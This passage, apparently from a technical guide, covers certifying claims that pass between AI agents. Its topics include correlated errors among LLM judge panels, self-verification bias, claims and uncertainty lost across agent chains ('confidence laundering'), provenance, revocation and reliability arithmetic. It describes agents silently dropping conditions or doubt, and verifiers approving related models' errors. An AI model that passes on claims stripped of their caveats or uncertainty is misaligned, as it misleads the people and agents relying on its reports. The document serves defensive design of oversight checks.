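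The panel was worth only 2.7 independent judges even on items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, and 2.0 on a different test with fixed answers. Its low worth is therefore not just a result of counting reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences as errors, though the annotators did often disagree. The stable methods Kohli tried for combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

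In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. Their main panel had ten judges, made by running each of five fairly small models with two different sets of instructions. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
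| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: ten judges from five small models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: three leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three leading models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were all wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The equivalent number measures how much statistical information the votes contain, but Hossain and colleagues caution that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

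Choosing certifiers from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small one reduced the correlation to 0.07. But small models make more mistakes, and a mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The mixed panel did better on a second set of questions, about safety.

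An earlier and much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Some of this agreement probably arises because one wrong answer is more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. But more accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company.

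Forecasts show a similar pattern. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically among human forecasters.

### Models that judge their own or related output

The certifier can also share the producer's blind spots. If the research agent and the certifier run on the same model, whatever misled the agent may also mislead the certifier.

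*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Models checked their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. The researchers measured the benefit of checking as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. Checking answers from other families brought the largest gains, and self-checking brought the smallest. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family.

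To see whether similarity was responsible, Lu and colleagues compared the text of different models' solutions. They examined 24 pairs within families and 108 pairs across families. In both groups, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

The small gains from self-checking may be due to bias, but they may also arise because some models already check their work while solving, which leaves less for a second check to find. Qwen3 models showed signs of such checking in 96% of their outputs and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in questions of fact. A claim about a plant inspection is closer to a question of fact, so the certifier needs to use a different model and have access to the register.

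Hiding the producer's name may not reduce bias much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did, and that concealing which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias.

The evidence for favouritism is mixed, though. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, found no strong tendency for judges to be lenient towards models from their own family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models show no detectable preference for their own output over that of other models. But if models all favour machine-written text, as that paper's title suggests, certifiers built on different models could still make the same mistakes.

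### Measuring dependence with known answers

To measure dependence, the relying agent needs a sample of claims it knows to be true or false, along with each certifier's verdict on them. It then counts how often both certifiers approve the same claim. Suppose the sample includes 300 false reports, and each certifier approves 30 of them. If the certifiers were independent, both would approve about three of the same false reports. If both in fact approve 15, that is five times as many as independence predicts.

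The agent can use the joint rate, 15/300 or 5%, directly in the odds calculation, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. If both certifiers approve 85% of true reports, the probability after two certificates could be from 0.73 to 0.88. Showing that certifiers are independent is even harder. If they approved none of the 300 false reports together, the joint rate could still be about 1%, the rate independence predicts.

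In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) use this kind of count to decide when a panel's agreement is unsafe. They changed numbers or names in true statements and asked three small models to judge the altered statements without sources. They counted only false statements that a stronger model could recognise as false. All three judges accepted 15.9% of the statements with altered numbers, 3.1 times the rate expected if they had erred independently. They all accepted only 3.1% of those with altered names, but this was 18 times the independent rate. A buyer should look at both the rate and the multiple, because a large multiple of a very small rate may do little harm.

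Counting disagreements between certifiers can't replace checking them against known answers, because a false claim that they all approve produces no disagreement. An average correlation can also mislead. In one test, Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that judges with a shared bias were wrong together more often. The correlation among all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made them look more independent even though the majority became less reliable.

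The measurement also goes out of date. Deciding by majority vote, Zhou and Lin's panel accepted about 1% of one kind of false claim but 43% of claims with altered numbers. The purchasing agent should therefore repeat the test when a certifier changes its model or new kinds of report arrive.

### When dependence is unknown

Without a labelled sample, the purchasing agent should usually count the two certificates as one and use 0.692. However, the second certificate could slightly reduce the probability. If the certifiers approve the same false reports but wrongly refuse different true ones, both approve 80% of true reports and 10% of false ones, which gives 0.667. The certifiers' individual error rates can't rule this out.

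The agent can also look for a different kind of evidence, such as an engineer's visit to the plant instead of another search of the register. Any evidence can help if the first certifiers relied only on what their models learned in training. When Zhou and Lin gave their three judges trusted reference texts, the judges no longer unanimously accepted any of the altered statements.

Those texts were reliable and directly relevant, which a real search can't guarantee. On scientific claims, a simple search tool cut the share of false claims accepted from 21% to about 2%, but it also cut the share of true claims accepted from about 60% to about 30%. If every certifier consults the same reference, an error in it will mislead them all.

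## Keeping a certificate attached to its claim, and withdrawing it

The sample certificate covers one exact statement about the inspection of the supplier's northern plant, number 4417, including the condition that it repair two fire doors. The purchasing agent may never see that statement, because the other agents shorten and copy the report before it arrives. The purchasing agent then has to decide whether the certificate still applies to the version it receives.

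A digital signature can't distinguish a harmless rewording from a false statement, because it covers exact text and any change fails the check. Agents can avoid this failure by leaving the certificate untouched and putting a reference to it next to their own wording. The signature then passes, but it covers the text in the certificate rather than the wording the purchasing agent reads.

### How "passed its inspection" becomes "is safe"

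| Who writes it | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier | Plant 4417 passed the inspection of 12 March 2026, on condition that it repair two fire doors | Nothing |
| Summarising agent | The northern plant passed its March inspection | The condition disappeared |
| Translating agent | The supplier passed its March inspection | One plant became the whole company |
| Profile agent | The supplier is safe (certified, 0.955) | A past event became a present fact |

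Each agent could defend its edit as a reasonable shortening, but the last line can be false even though the certifier was right. The plant may never have repaired the doors, or the supplier's other plant may have failed.

Staab and Muller (2010) present *MITRA*, a general model of how agents exchange information about whom to trust. They point out that a sender can mislead without stating anything false, by leaving out part of the information or its context. They recommend attaching to every item the context it applies to and a measure of its uncertainty, and passing both along with it. They also describe two ways to check the path a message took. The receiver can ask some of the agents on the path whether they sent the message in that form, or the agents can sign their versions, which shows who made which change. Signatures would identify the summarising agent as the one that dropped the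 condition, but wouldn't stop it from doing so.

### Three ways to keep them together

The simplest method is to send the signed statement unchanged with any summary, so the purchasing agent can read what the certifier approved. This suits a single important claim, but a long report might contain hundreds, and agents summarise because the next agent can't use all that text. The original may also be confidential. The purchasing agent still has to notice when the summary differs from the signed statement.

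A certifier can instead attach the certificate to a normalised claim, with fixed fields for the plant, the event, the date, the result and any conditions. Software then tests whether each new wording still means the same thing by checking for entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Checking in both directions gives four possible results.

| Certified claim entails the new wording | New wording entails the certified claim | Example | What the certificate is worth |
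|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Plant 4417 passed on 12 March 2026, provided that it repairs two fire doors | It applies in full |
| Yes | No | Plant 4417 had a safety inspection in March 2026 | The rating is a minimum, but information is missing |
| No | Yes | The certified claim, plus "and has had no serious accident since 2023" | It applies to only part of the statement |
| No | No | The supplier is safe | It doesn't apply |

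In the second row, the new statement is at least as probable as the certified one, because it is true in every case where the certified one is. In the third row, the new statement can't be more probable than the certified one. If the accident claim alone has a probability of 0.70, the merged statement has a probability between 0.655 and 0.70, depending on how the two claims are related. An agent that merges the claims but keeps the 0.955 considerably overstates the evidence.

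The entailment test makes errors of its own because some cases are hard to classify. For example, whether "passed on condition" entails "passed" depends on what the inspectorate means by a pass, and a language model may answer either way. Suppose 20 out of 100 rewrites change the meaning, and the test accepts two of these along with 76 of the 80 faithful ones. About 2.6% of the accepted rewrites then have the wrong meaning. If those statements are false, the probability that a certified statement is true falls from 0.955 to 0.930, below the 0.952 that the buyer needs.

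He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, avoid this judgement by requiring an exact match. Their checkpoint, designed for AI agents that keep memories between sessions, splits a draft reply into single statements. It lets through a statement about the agent or its user only if the statement matches a stored claim that has enough evidence, is still current, and may be shown to the recipient. A separate rule stops a model's guess from becoming a recorded observation, however often the agent stores and retrieves it.

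In 24 cases that He and Yu wrote by hand, the checkpoint blocked all 19 unsafe statements and let through all five supported ones. A simpler rule that relied on source labels let through 18 of the 19 unsafe statements. But the cases were already in structured form, and the software doesn't extract claims from ordinary prose, where a lost condition would be easiest to miss.

The remaining method is to certify again after every change. The certifier would find that an inspection register can't establish "the supplier is safe" and mark the claim unverifiable. This is the safest method for translations and for conclusions drawn from several claims, but it takes the most work because every rewrite needs a new check. Like resubmission, it also gives a false claim more chances to be certified, unless the certifier links each new request to its earlier verdicts.

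A buyer of brake parts could insist on the original text for the most important claim, use the entailment test to filter the rest, and pay for a new certificate only when an agent draws a new conclusion.

### What happens to claims over five agents

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much claims change as agents pass them on. They passed each claim, taken from the Wikipedia-based fact-checking dataset FEVER, through five agents in a row, and each agent had to write a short summary for the next. Some chains used the same model for all five agents, with a separate set of chains for each of five models. Others used a different model for each agent, always in the order Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite. They ran each claim three times in every set-up.

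In the text-only chains, each agent saw only the previous agent's summary. In the other chains, each agent received a structured record with the claim, whether evidence supported it, its source, the evidence, and the agents the claim had passed through. The agent then had to return the claim and the record in the same structure.

Cao and Dou compared each output with the original claim by testing entailment in both directions. They set the test's thresholds using 145 outputs that a language model had labelled and a person had corrected. They also estimated how much of each output had no support in either the original claim or the evidence.

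| Chain | Same meaning after first agent | Same meaning after fifth agent | Unsupported share of the fifth output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, text only | 74.7% | 62.7% | 31% |
| One model, with record | 98.1% | 97.0% | 2% |
| Five models, text only | 93.5% | 31.3% | 59% |
| Five models, with record | 100% | 95.7% | 3% |

After the text had passed through five different models, fewer than a third of the claims still had their original meaning, and 21% of the outputs contradicted the original. A certificate attached at the start would usually end up attached to a different claim.

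This doesn't show that mixing models is harmful in itself. The largest drop, from 79.3% to 41.6%, came when Mistral took over from Llama. The order of the models never changed, so the cause could be Mistral, its place in the sequence, or the text it received. The mixed chain also started higher because Qwen always went first, while the one-model figures are averages over all five models.

The structured record helped a lot, but the experiment can't show which part of it helped. The agents may have been more likely to copy the claim because it had its own field. In the mixed chain, the measured difference in meaning between the original and the first three agents' outputs was zero to three decimal places. An agent that has to combine ten reports into one paragraph can't copy them all. Cao and Dou recommend testing the parts of the record separately.

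The record survived less well than the claim. An output counted as intact only if it had the right format and the correct support status, source, evidence and history. In the one-model chains, 84% to 94% of outputs were intact at each stage. In the mixed chain, nearly all outputs from the first three agents were intact, but only 64.6% of Mistral's were. For Granite, the last agent, the figure was 99.9%.

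Cao and Dou compared each agent's output with the record that agent had been given, so an agent could pass even if the record had been damaged at an earlier step. Granite's score therefore doesn't mean that the records recovered. At most 64.6% of the mixed chains can have kept the record intact throughout, because no more than that passed at the fourth stage, but Cao and Dou didn't count how many did. If a certificate's identifier were one of the fields, a purchasing agent that checked only the last hop could easily overestimate how carefully the earlier agents had handled it.

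The models were small, with about four to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may preserve claims better. FEVER's evidence was insufficient for all the claims, so the experiment doesn't show how well agents preserve supported claims. The agents had instructions to write a "concise verified summary", although they had nothing to verify the claims with. This wording may have encouraged some of them to correct or expand what they received, and it could lead a later reader to think someone had checked the claims.

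### Confidence laundering

An agent can also keep a claim but lose the doubt about it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in its title for cases where an agent makes an uncertain decision and passes on the result without the uncertainty, so the next agent trusts it too much.

They illustrate the problem with an agent that has to choose one of three search queries. In one case it gives the queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the same query both times, so the next agent can't tell a confident choice from a near tie, no matter how it analyzes the query.

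The same thing could happen before certification. If the research agent was unsure which of two similarly named plants made the supplier's parts and then wrote "plant 4417", the certifier would see only the number. The certifier could correctly confirm that plant 4417 passed even if the parts came from the other plant.

Shi and colleagues tested how well different kinds of handoff preserve a model's uncertainty. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, searched the web and answered questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and labelled the model uncertain on that question if the answers spread over many groups. They then tried to predict this label from what the model passed on.

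| What the next agent receives | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a single uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen uncertain case above a randomly chosen stable one, so guessing scores 0.5. It is probably a better guide here than accuracy. By one of the paper's measures, the model was highly uncertain on about 79% of the questions. If this test used the same measure, always answering "uncertain" would have been as accurate as the written description.

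A single score did only slightly better than the answer alone. Shi and colleagues say a score isn't enough because it doesn't show where the doubt comes from and because scores from different steps are hard to combine. Suppose two certificates both give a probability of 0.80. One certifier wasn't sure which plant the report meant, while the other used a register eight months out of date. The purchasing agent should ask for the plant number in the first case and a newer inspection in the second, but it can't tell from the score which case it has.

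They also found that downstream models were less overconfident when given information about uncertainty. However, the comparison in the table measures only whether the label can be predicted, not whether the next agent makes better decisions. The label measures how stable the model's answers are, so, as with epistemic warrant, a model that makes the same mistake 20 times would count as certain.

Shi and colleagues favour passing on the internal data, which they call latent uncertainty. This would be difficult for certificates because the receiving agent needs a compatible model, commercial providers often don't give access to their models' internal states, and people can't read the data. A written reason recovered much of the lost information and works between any two agents, so a certificate could state the main source of doubt next to the probability, for example "register entry matches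 on name and date, but has no plant number".

### What a provenance record holds

A provenance record can preserve more of this background. PROV, a 2013 W3C standard, describes history in terms of entities (such as a document), activities (such as writing a summary) and agents (the people or programs responsible). It records which activities used or produced each entity, and which entities came from others. PROV-AGENT, a later extension, adapts PROV to the work of AI agents.

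C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, is mainly for images, video and similar files. It attaches a signed record of a file's creation and edits, with a hash that ties the record to the content. The hash stops matching once an agent rewrites the content, as happens with any signature over exact content, and a copy of the file may lose the record.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what AI agents do. It distinguishes nine kinds of link between the items in a record and sorts them into four groups.

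| Links | Example | How to establish them |
|---|---|---|
| Use, generate, update | The research agent opened the register entry | Usually from the software's log |
| Derive | The profile entry is a rewritten version of the summary | By checking whether one text came from the other |
| Trigger, depend on | The purchasing agent ordered because the profile showed a pass | Usually by running the step again without the profile |
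| Support, contradict, invalidate | The register entry supports the claim that the plant passed | By reading both and making a judgement |

A log can prove that the research agent opened the register entry, but not that the entry supports the claim. Wang and colleagues point out that information can influence a decision without justifying it. For example, an agent can act on a false item in its memory.

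They therefore recommend recording whether the software logged each link, a person or model inferred it later, or the agent declared it. An agent's own declaration, such as a citation in its report, is the weakest of these, because the cited source may not support the claim. If a buyer counts links without looking at their origin, a report with ten unchecked citations may look better supported than one with a single citation that the certifier has read.

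Even a complete and genuine history doesn't show that a claim is true, because agents can accurately pass on a register entry that was wrong from the start. Signing the history would protect everything in it from later changes, including any wrong judgement about whether the claim is supported.

Wang and colleagues found no reports of tamper-evident records in the descriptions of the systems they reviewed, so whoever runs the agent could edit its log. None of the 25 benchmark entries they list tests the whole chain from evidence to final action. They built their collection by following citations from 15 starting papers, so they may have missed systems that do better. They also note that removing confidential details from a record to protect privacy can remove what an auditor would need to check.

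### Expiry and revocation

A certificate can stop being useful because time has passed or because someone has discovered a problem. An expiry date, which the certifier sets in advance, covers the first case, and revocation covers the second.

He and Yu keep the age of a claim separate from the evidence for it. Their system marks a claim as stale once its period of validity ends, however good the evidence, and the agent must then either add the date or stay silent. After a new inspection, the new claim replaces the old one for current questions, but the old one stays on file. This lets an auditor see later what information the purchasing agent had when it placed an order.

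The reason for a revocation matters too, and a status of "revoked" alone doesn't give it. If someone has stolen the certifier's signing key, the claim may still be true, and the certifier only has to check and sign it again. If the certifier has found a fault in its method, the certificate no longer counts as evidence, and a buyer with no other evidence returns to the base rate of 0.70. If the certifier has found that the plant failed, the claim is false.

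Revocation can be valuable even if the certifier finds only some of its mistakes. In the running example, 30 out of 660 certificates are for false reports. Suppose the certifier later discovers and revokes ten of them. Of the 650 that remain, 630, or 96.9%, are for true reports. A buyer who checks for revocations gains about $708 per purchase on average, compared with $91 for one who doesn't.

Web certificates show how hard it is to ensure that those relying on a certificate check whether it has been withdrawn. A web certificate ties a public key to a domain name, and browsers check it when they open a secure connection. The issuer may have to revoke it before it expires, for example if someone steals the website's private key. Issuers originally published revocation lists for browsers to download, but the lists grew long. The later Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) let a browser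 check the status of one certificate at a time, but this revealed to the issuer which sites people were visiting. Many browsers also connected anyway if no answer arrived, so an attacker who could block the answer could keep using a revoked certificate.

The industry has since moved towards shorter lifetimes. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime from 398 days in stages. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025 in favour of revocation lists, and has begun to offer certificates that last about six days.

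A short lifetime limits the damage when an agent misses a revocation. The sample certificate lasts 92 days. If the certifier revoked it on 1 April, an agent that never checked the revocation list could rely on it for another 80 days. With a seven-day certificate, it could do so for at most a week. But the certifier would need to issue about 13 certificates to cover the same period and check the register again each time, because a new signature without a new check would only make old evidence look recent. Short lifetimes therefore suit claims that software can check with little effort, and are less practical if someone has to visit the plant.

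The relying agent also needs a rule for when it can't reach the revocation list. An agent buying paper clips could reasonably go ahead, but one buying brake parts should wait. The software must also distinguish a failed check from a good result. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026), a study of AI-built databases, describes a program that stored a message about a usage limit as if it were the model's answer and reused it for 1,123 prompts. A purchasing agent could make a similar mistake by reading an error page as "not revoked".

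### Recalling a certificate that agents have already used

Expiry and revocation work reasonably well on the web because a browser makes a new connection each time it visits a site. But once an agent has used a certified claim to write a profile, the profile has no expiry date of its own, and its readers have no reason to check the revocation list.

Scientific papers have the same weakness. Hsiao and Schneider reported in 2021 that, of 13,252 passages citing biomedical papers after their retraction, only about 5% acknowledged the retraction. Publishing a notice doesn't correct work that already depends on a paper or stop people from using the paper again.

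A dependency graph records what each conclusion relies on, so software can find everything that a withdrawn certificate affects. Suppose the inspectorate corrects its register on 4 May because the March entry belonged to another company's plant, which leaves no record of a March inspection at plant 4417. By then, four agents have used the certificate.

| Agent | What it produced | What is enough to support it | After the recall |
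|---|---|---|---|
| Profile agent | "Plant 4417 passed its March inspection" | The certificate | No support left |
| Compliance agent | "Plant 4417 may legally operate" | The certificate, or the plant's operating licence | The licence still supports it |
| Report agent | A report that repeats both statements | The profile for one, the compliance agent's finding for the other | Only the statement about operating remains |
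| Purchasing agent | An order for brake parts | Both statements in the report | No support left |

The recall takes five steps:

1. The certifier adds the certificate to its list of withdrawn certificates, with the date and the reason.
2. Software follows the links from the certificate to the profile and the compliance finding, and from there to the report and the order.
3. For each item, it checks whether at least one complete set of support remains.
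4. It removes or marks the items that have none, starting with those closest to the certificate.
5. It alerts whoever is responsible for any action that relied on them.

The test in step 3 comes from He and Yu. A claim keeps its support only if at least one complete set of the things it depends on survives, and each set has to include the original sources. So if the licensing authority granted the licence because of the same register entry, the licence also depends on the mistake, and the compliance agent's finding has to be withdrawn too.

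If the software removed only what relied directly on the certificate, it would never reach the order. It also has to handle loops, such as when the profile and the report cite each other. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which describes a checker for conversations with language models, proves that a search can follow every recorded link and still finish despite loops if it keeps track of the records it has visited. Another reason to trace each set back to its original sources is that agents in a loop could otherwise appear to support each other after the certificate is withdrawn.

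Choudhary tested this kind of recall with real retractions. Claude Sonnet read 300 abstracts of cancer research, 61 of them from papers that journals had since retracted, and built a database of facts and conclusions. For each conclusion it wrote, the model also had to list the sets of evidence that would be enough to support it. Choudhary calls these lists receipts. Software derived most of the database's 24,381 items from the facts using fixed rules.

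Choudhary then removed the retracted papers and ran 300 searches, counting those that still returned at least one item that should have gone.

| Clean-up method | Searches with invalid results |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Delete only the facts taken directly from retracted papers | 28.0% |
| Follow all the receipts | 0.8% |
| Follow the receipts, but delete every affected summary | 0.4% |

Ordinary deletion therefore left most of the problem unsolved. Following the receipts solved nearly all of it within about 20 milliseconds, without calling the model again, and still returned 99.9% of what a perfect clean-up would have.

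Rebuilding the database without the retracted papers makes the effect of the retractions impossible to identify, because the model's answers vary from one build to the next. Two builds from exactly the same papers differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248.

The receipts are the model's own account of what it relied on, so Choudhary audited them by removing the withdrawn evidence and asking the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. The receipts gave the right result 68% of the time for decisions that two names referred to the same thing, but only 33% of the time for summaries, where every error left in place a summary that should have been removed. The withdrawal affected only seven summaries, and the audit was inconclusive for one of them. In a larger test with ten random sets of deletions, 41% of 109 summary receipts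 were wrong.

The fault was mainly in how the system stored the receipts. The model listed evidence for each sentence, but the system treated the evidence for any one sentence as enough to support the whole summary, so one surviving source for one sentence could keep all the others in place. When Choudhary stored a separate receipt for each sentence, the receipts were right every time in the same test, and 88% of the time in a second test that removed one type of relationship from the whole database. The system could then delete individual sentences and keep 33 of the 35 affected summaries.

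This result favours certificates for single claims over certificates for whole reports. If the report agent had stored one list for both of its sentences, the operating licence would have protected the false statement about the inspection. But narrow receipts also changed the model's writing, from 181 sentences averaging 16 words to 857 averaging seven.

The audit can also miss a conclusion that no remaining source supports, because it tests whether the model would still reach that conclusion, and the model may do so from what it learned in training. Choudhary suggests having people check the results against the sources, but nobody has done this yet. The tests used only Claude models and at most 300 documents, and the reliability of the summary receipts varied widely between models and subjects.

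A recall across several companies would be harder. Choudhary's database and He and Yu's design each keep all the links in one place. The four agents in the example could belong to four companies, none of which would want to reveal all its suppliers and decisions. The certifier wouldn't know who had used its certificate. Each agent would have to check the list itself, work out which of its statements were affected, and notify the agents that had received them. If an agent kept no record, the notice would go no further.

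Software can mark the order as unsupported, but if the supplier has already shipped the brake parts, somebody has to decide whether to return them, test them or send an engineer to the plant. Wang and colleagues found that none of the benchmarks they listed tests whether provenance records help a system repair what it has done.

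## How reliability is calculated along a chain of agents

Suppose five agents pass the supplier claim along before the purchasing agent reads it, and each preserves its meaning with probability 0.95. Three commonly used rules for calculating the probability that the claim's meaning is intact after all five hops give very different results.

### Three rules for combining hops

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
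|---|---|---|
| Minimum, or weakest link | The lowest of the five probabilities | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 | 0.774 |
| Sum of failures | 1 − (5 × 0.05) | 0.75 |

The rules make different assumptions about which claims get damaged. Suppose 1,000 claims pass through five agents, and each agent damages 50 of them. If all five damage the same 50, perhaps because those claims contain conditions that every model tends to drop, 950 survive. If each damages a different 50, 750 survive. The product assumes that the agents' failures are independent, so each agent damages 5% of the claims that are still intact, and about 774 survive.

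When nobody knows how the failures are related, the first and last rules are the limits. If hop k preserves the claim with probability r_k, then

1 − (sum of all the 1 − r_k) ≤ probability of surviving every hop ≤ smallest r_k.

The upper limit holds because a claim can't get through all five hops intact more often than it gets through the least reliable one. The lower limit follows from Boole's inequality, under which the probability that at least one hop fails is never more than the sum of the hops' separate failure probabilities. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* multiplies the hops' reliabilities when failures are independent, but recommends the sum for cautious planning because it doesn't assume independence.

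The lowest reliability of any link is therefore an upper limit on the reliability of the chain. Anyone who uses it as an estimate assumes that all the damage falls on the same claims. It also doesn't account for the chain's length. With twenty hops instead of five, the minimum is still 0.95, while the product is 0.36 and the lower limit is zero.

The minimum can even rank chains in the wrong order. In a second chain, four agents preserve 99% of claims and the fifth preserves 81%. Its minimum is 0.81, compared with 0.95 for the chain above, but its product of 0.778 and lower limit of 0.77 are both slightly higher than the first chain's.

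The reliability of a real chain may well fall between the product and the minimum of its agents' reliabilities. In Cao and Dou's one-model, text-only chains, 62.7% of claims still had their original meaning after five agents. The first agent preserved 74.7%, and five independent hops at that rate would have preserved only 23%. Later agents may have distorted fewer claims because the same claims were vulnerable at every hop, or because there was less text left to shorten.

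### A certified claim after five hops

The certificate adds one more thing that can go wrong. The claim was true with probability 0.955 when the certifier approved it, and it survives the hops with probability 0.774, so it arrives true and intact with probability

0.955 × 0.774 = 0.739.

This calculation assumes that agents damage true and false claims equally often. Without that assumption, or independence between the hops, the probability could be anywhere from 0.705 to 0.95.

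The buyer of brake parts needs a reliability of at least 0.952 to break even. If we count every altered claim as false, even the most favourable case falls just short, and at 0.739 the buyer loses about $9,000 per purchase on average. This ceiling is enough to justify refusing to buy, even if we don't know how the agents' failures are related, but it can't justify a purchase because the actual reliability may be lower. For this buyer to break even, each of the five agents could damage no more than about one claim in 2,200.

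An altered claim may still happen to be true, so 0.739 is a little pessimistic about truth alone.

Some trust models also apply the minimum to the certificate itself. In *Integrating Indicators of Trustworthiness into Reputation-based Trust Models*, Hauke, Volk and colleagues take the lower of the certifier's reliability and the quality it certifies. The buyer uses this minimum only if it exceeds the buyer's own initial estimate, and gradually replaces it with direct experience of the provider. For a certifier that is right 90% of the time and a claim rated 0.955, the minimum is 0.90.

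The minimum is too low for the supplier claim, because 95.5% of the claims this certifier approves are true even though only 90% of its verdicts are right. The minimum is an upper limit when every step has to go right, as with hops between agents. That limit doesn't apply to a certifier, because a claim can be true even if the certifier is wrong about it.

### Where to put the checks

A buyer can improve the chain by checking each agent's output against its input. If a check at hop k catches a share v of that hop's errors and the agent corrects them, *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* gives the improved probability as

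1 − (1 − r_k)(1 − v).

If checks catch 80% of errors, each hop's failure rate falls from 5% to 1%. The probability that the claim is still correct after five hops is then 0.99⁵, or 0.951, compared with 0.774 without checks.

The formula counts a caught error as a success, which assumes that someone repairs it. If the check can only discard damaged claims, about 82% of claims reach the end, and 95% of those are intact. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which would waste work or discard good claims.

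The paper illustrates the effect with invented figures. If each agent is right 55% of the time, only 5% of five-agent chains produce a correct result. If each agent is right 92% of the time and checks catch half the errors, more than 80% do. Most of this improvement comes from the better agents, since adding the same checks to the weaker agents would raise the share of correct results only to 28%.

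The other option is a single check at the end. Suppose a second certifier, with the usual acceptance rates of 90% and 10%, examines the statement that the purchasing agent receives, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first certifier or the agents. Before this check, the odds that the statement is true and intact are 0.739 to 0.261, or about 2.8 to 1. Approval multiplies the odds by 9, to about 25 to 1, which is a probability of 0.962.

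This can't be compared directly with 0.951, because that figure leaves out the chance that the claim was false from the start. Including the first certificate gives the following results.

| Checks | Claims the buyer can use | Probability that such a claim is true and intact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.739 |
| At every hop, with repairs | 100% | 0.908 |
| Once, at the end | 69% | 0.962 |
| Both | 83% | 0.989 |

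With the end check alone, the buyer of brake parts gains about $411 per purchase. But the check rejects 31% of claims, and about a quarter of those are true and intact. Checks at every hop let all the claims through but leave the buyer below its threshold, because they can't detect a claim that was false when the certifier approved it.

The probability reaches 0.962 only if the end check is independent. If the first certifier repeated its register search and made the same mistakes, it would approve every false claim that arrived intact, and the probability would be 0.927. For the same reason, checks at the hops shouldn't run on the agent's own model.

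An end check is preferable when the final statement still names the plant and the date, so that someone can look it up, and when the buyer can tolerate losing some good claims. The capability paper supports this with the end-to-end argument, a 1984 principle of network design. The argument holds that the layers in between can make errors rarer, but only the endpoints can establish that an answer is correct.

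Checks at each hop are better when nobody could verify the final statement, such as an overall supplier score that an agent computed from forty claims. They are also better when an agent acts on the claim midway, for instance by paying a deposit, because a check at the end would come too late. Each check needs only one agent's input and output, and together the checks show which agent made the mistake.

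Long chains usually need a check at every hop as well as one at the end. After twenty hops, an end check alone would approve only 37% of claims, and about 18% of those would be false or altered. Adding checks at every hop raises the probability that an approved claim is true and unaltered from 82% to 97%.

Although the reliability of the weakest hop is a poor estimate of the whole chain's reliability, a buyer that can check only one hop should check that one. In the chain with four agents at 99% and one at 81%, a check that catches 80% of the 81% agent's errors raises the product from 0.778 to 0.924. In the chain with five equal agents, the same check on any one of them raises it only from 0.774 to 0.806.

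### Discounting an opinion by trust in the messenger

The rules above assume that each agent either preserves a claim or damages it. Subjective logic also allows for doubt about how reliable the agent is. It uses trust discounting, which gives a message less weight the less the receiver trusts the agent that sent it. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) lists trust discounting among the framework's standard operations, and *PaTAS* (2025) applies it to trust in neural networks.

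The certifier had found eight of the research agent's ten earlier reports true, so its opinion of the agent is 0.67 belief, 0.17 disbelief and 0.17 uncertainty. A messenger passes this opinion to the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent has checked 18 of the messenger's past recommendations and found 17 sound, so its opinion of the messenger is 0.85 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.10 uncertainty.

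Discounting multiplies the belief and disbelief in the message by the belief in the messenger. Whatever remains becomes uncertainty:

- belief: 0.85 × 0.67 = 0.57
- disbelief: 0.85 × 0.17 = 0.14
- uncertainty: 1 − 0.57 − 0.14 = 0.29

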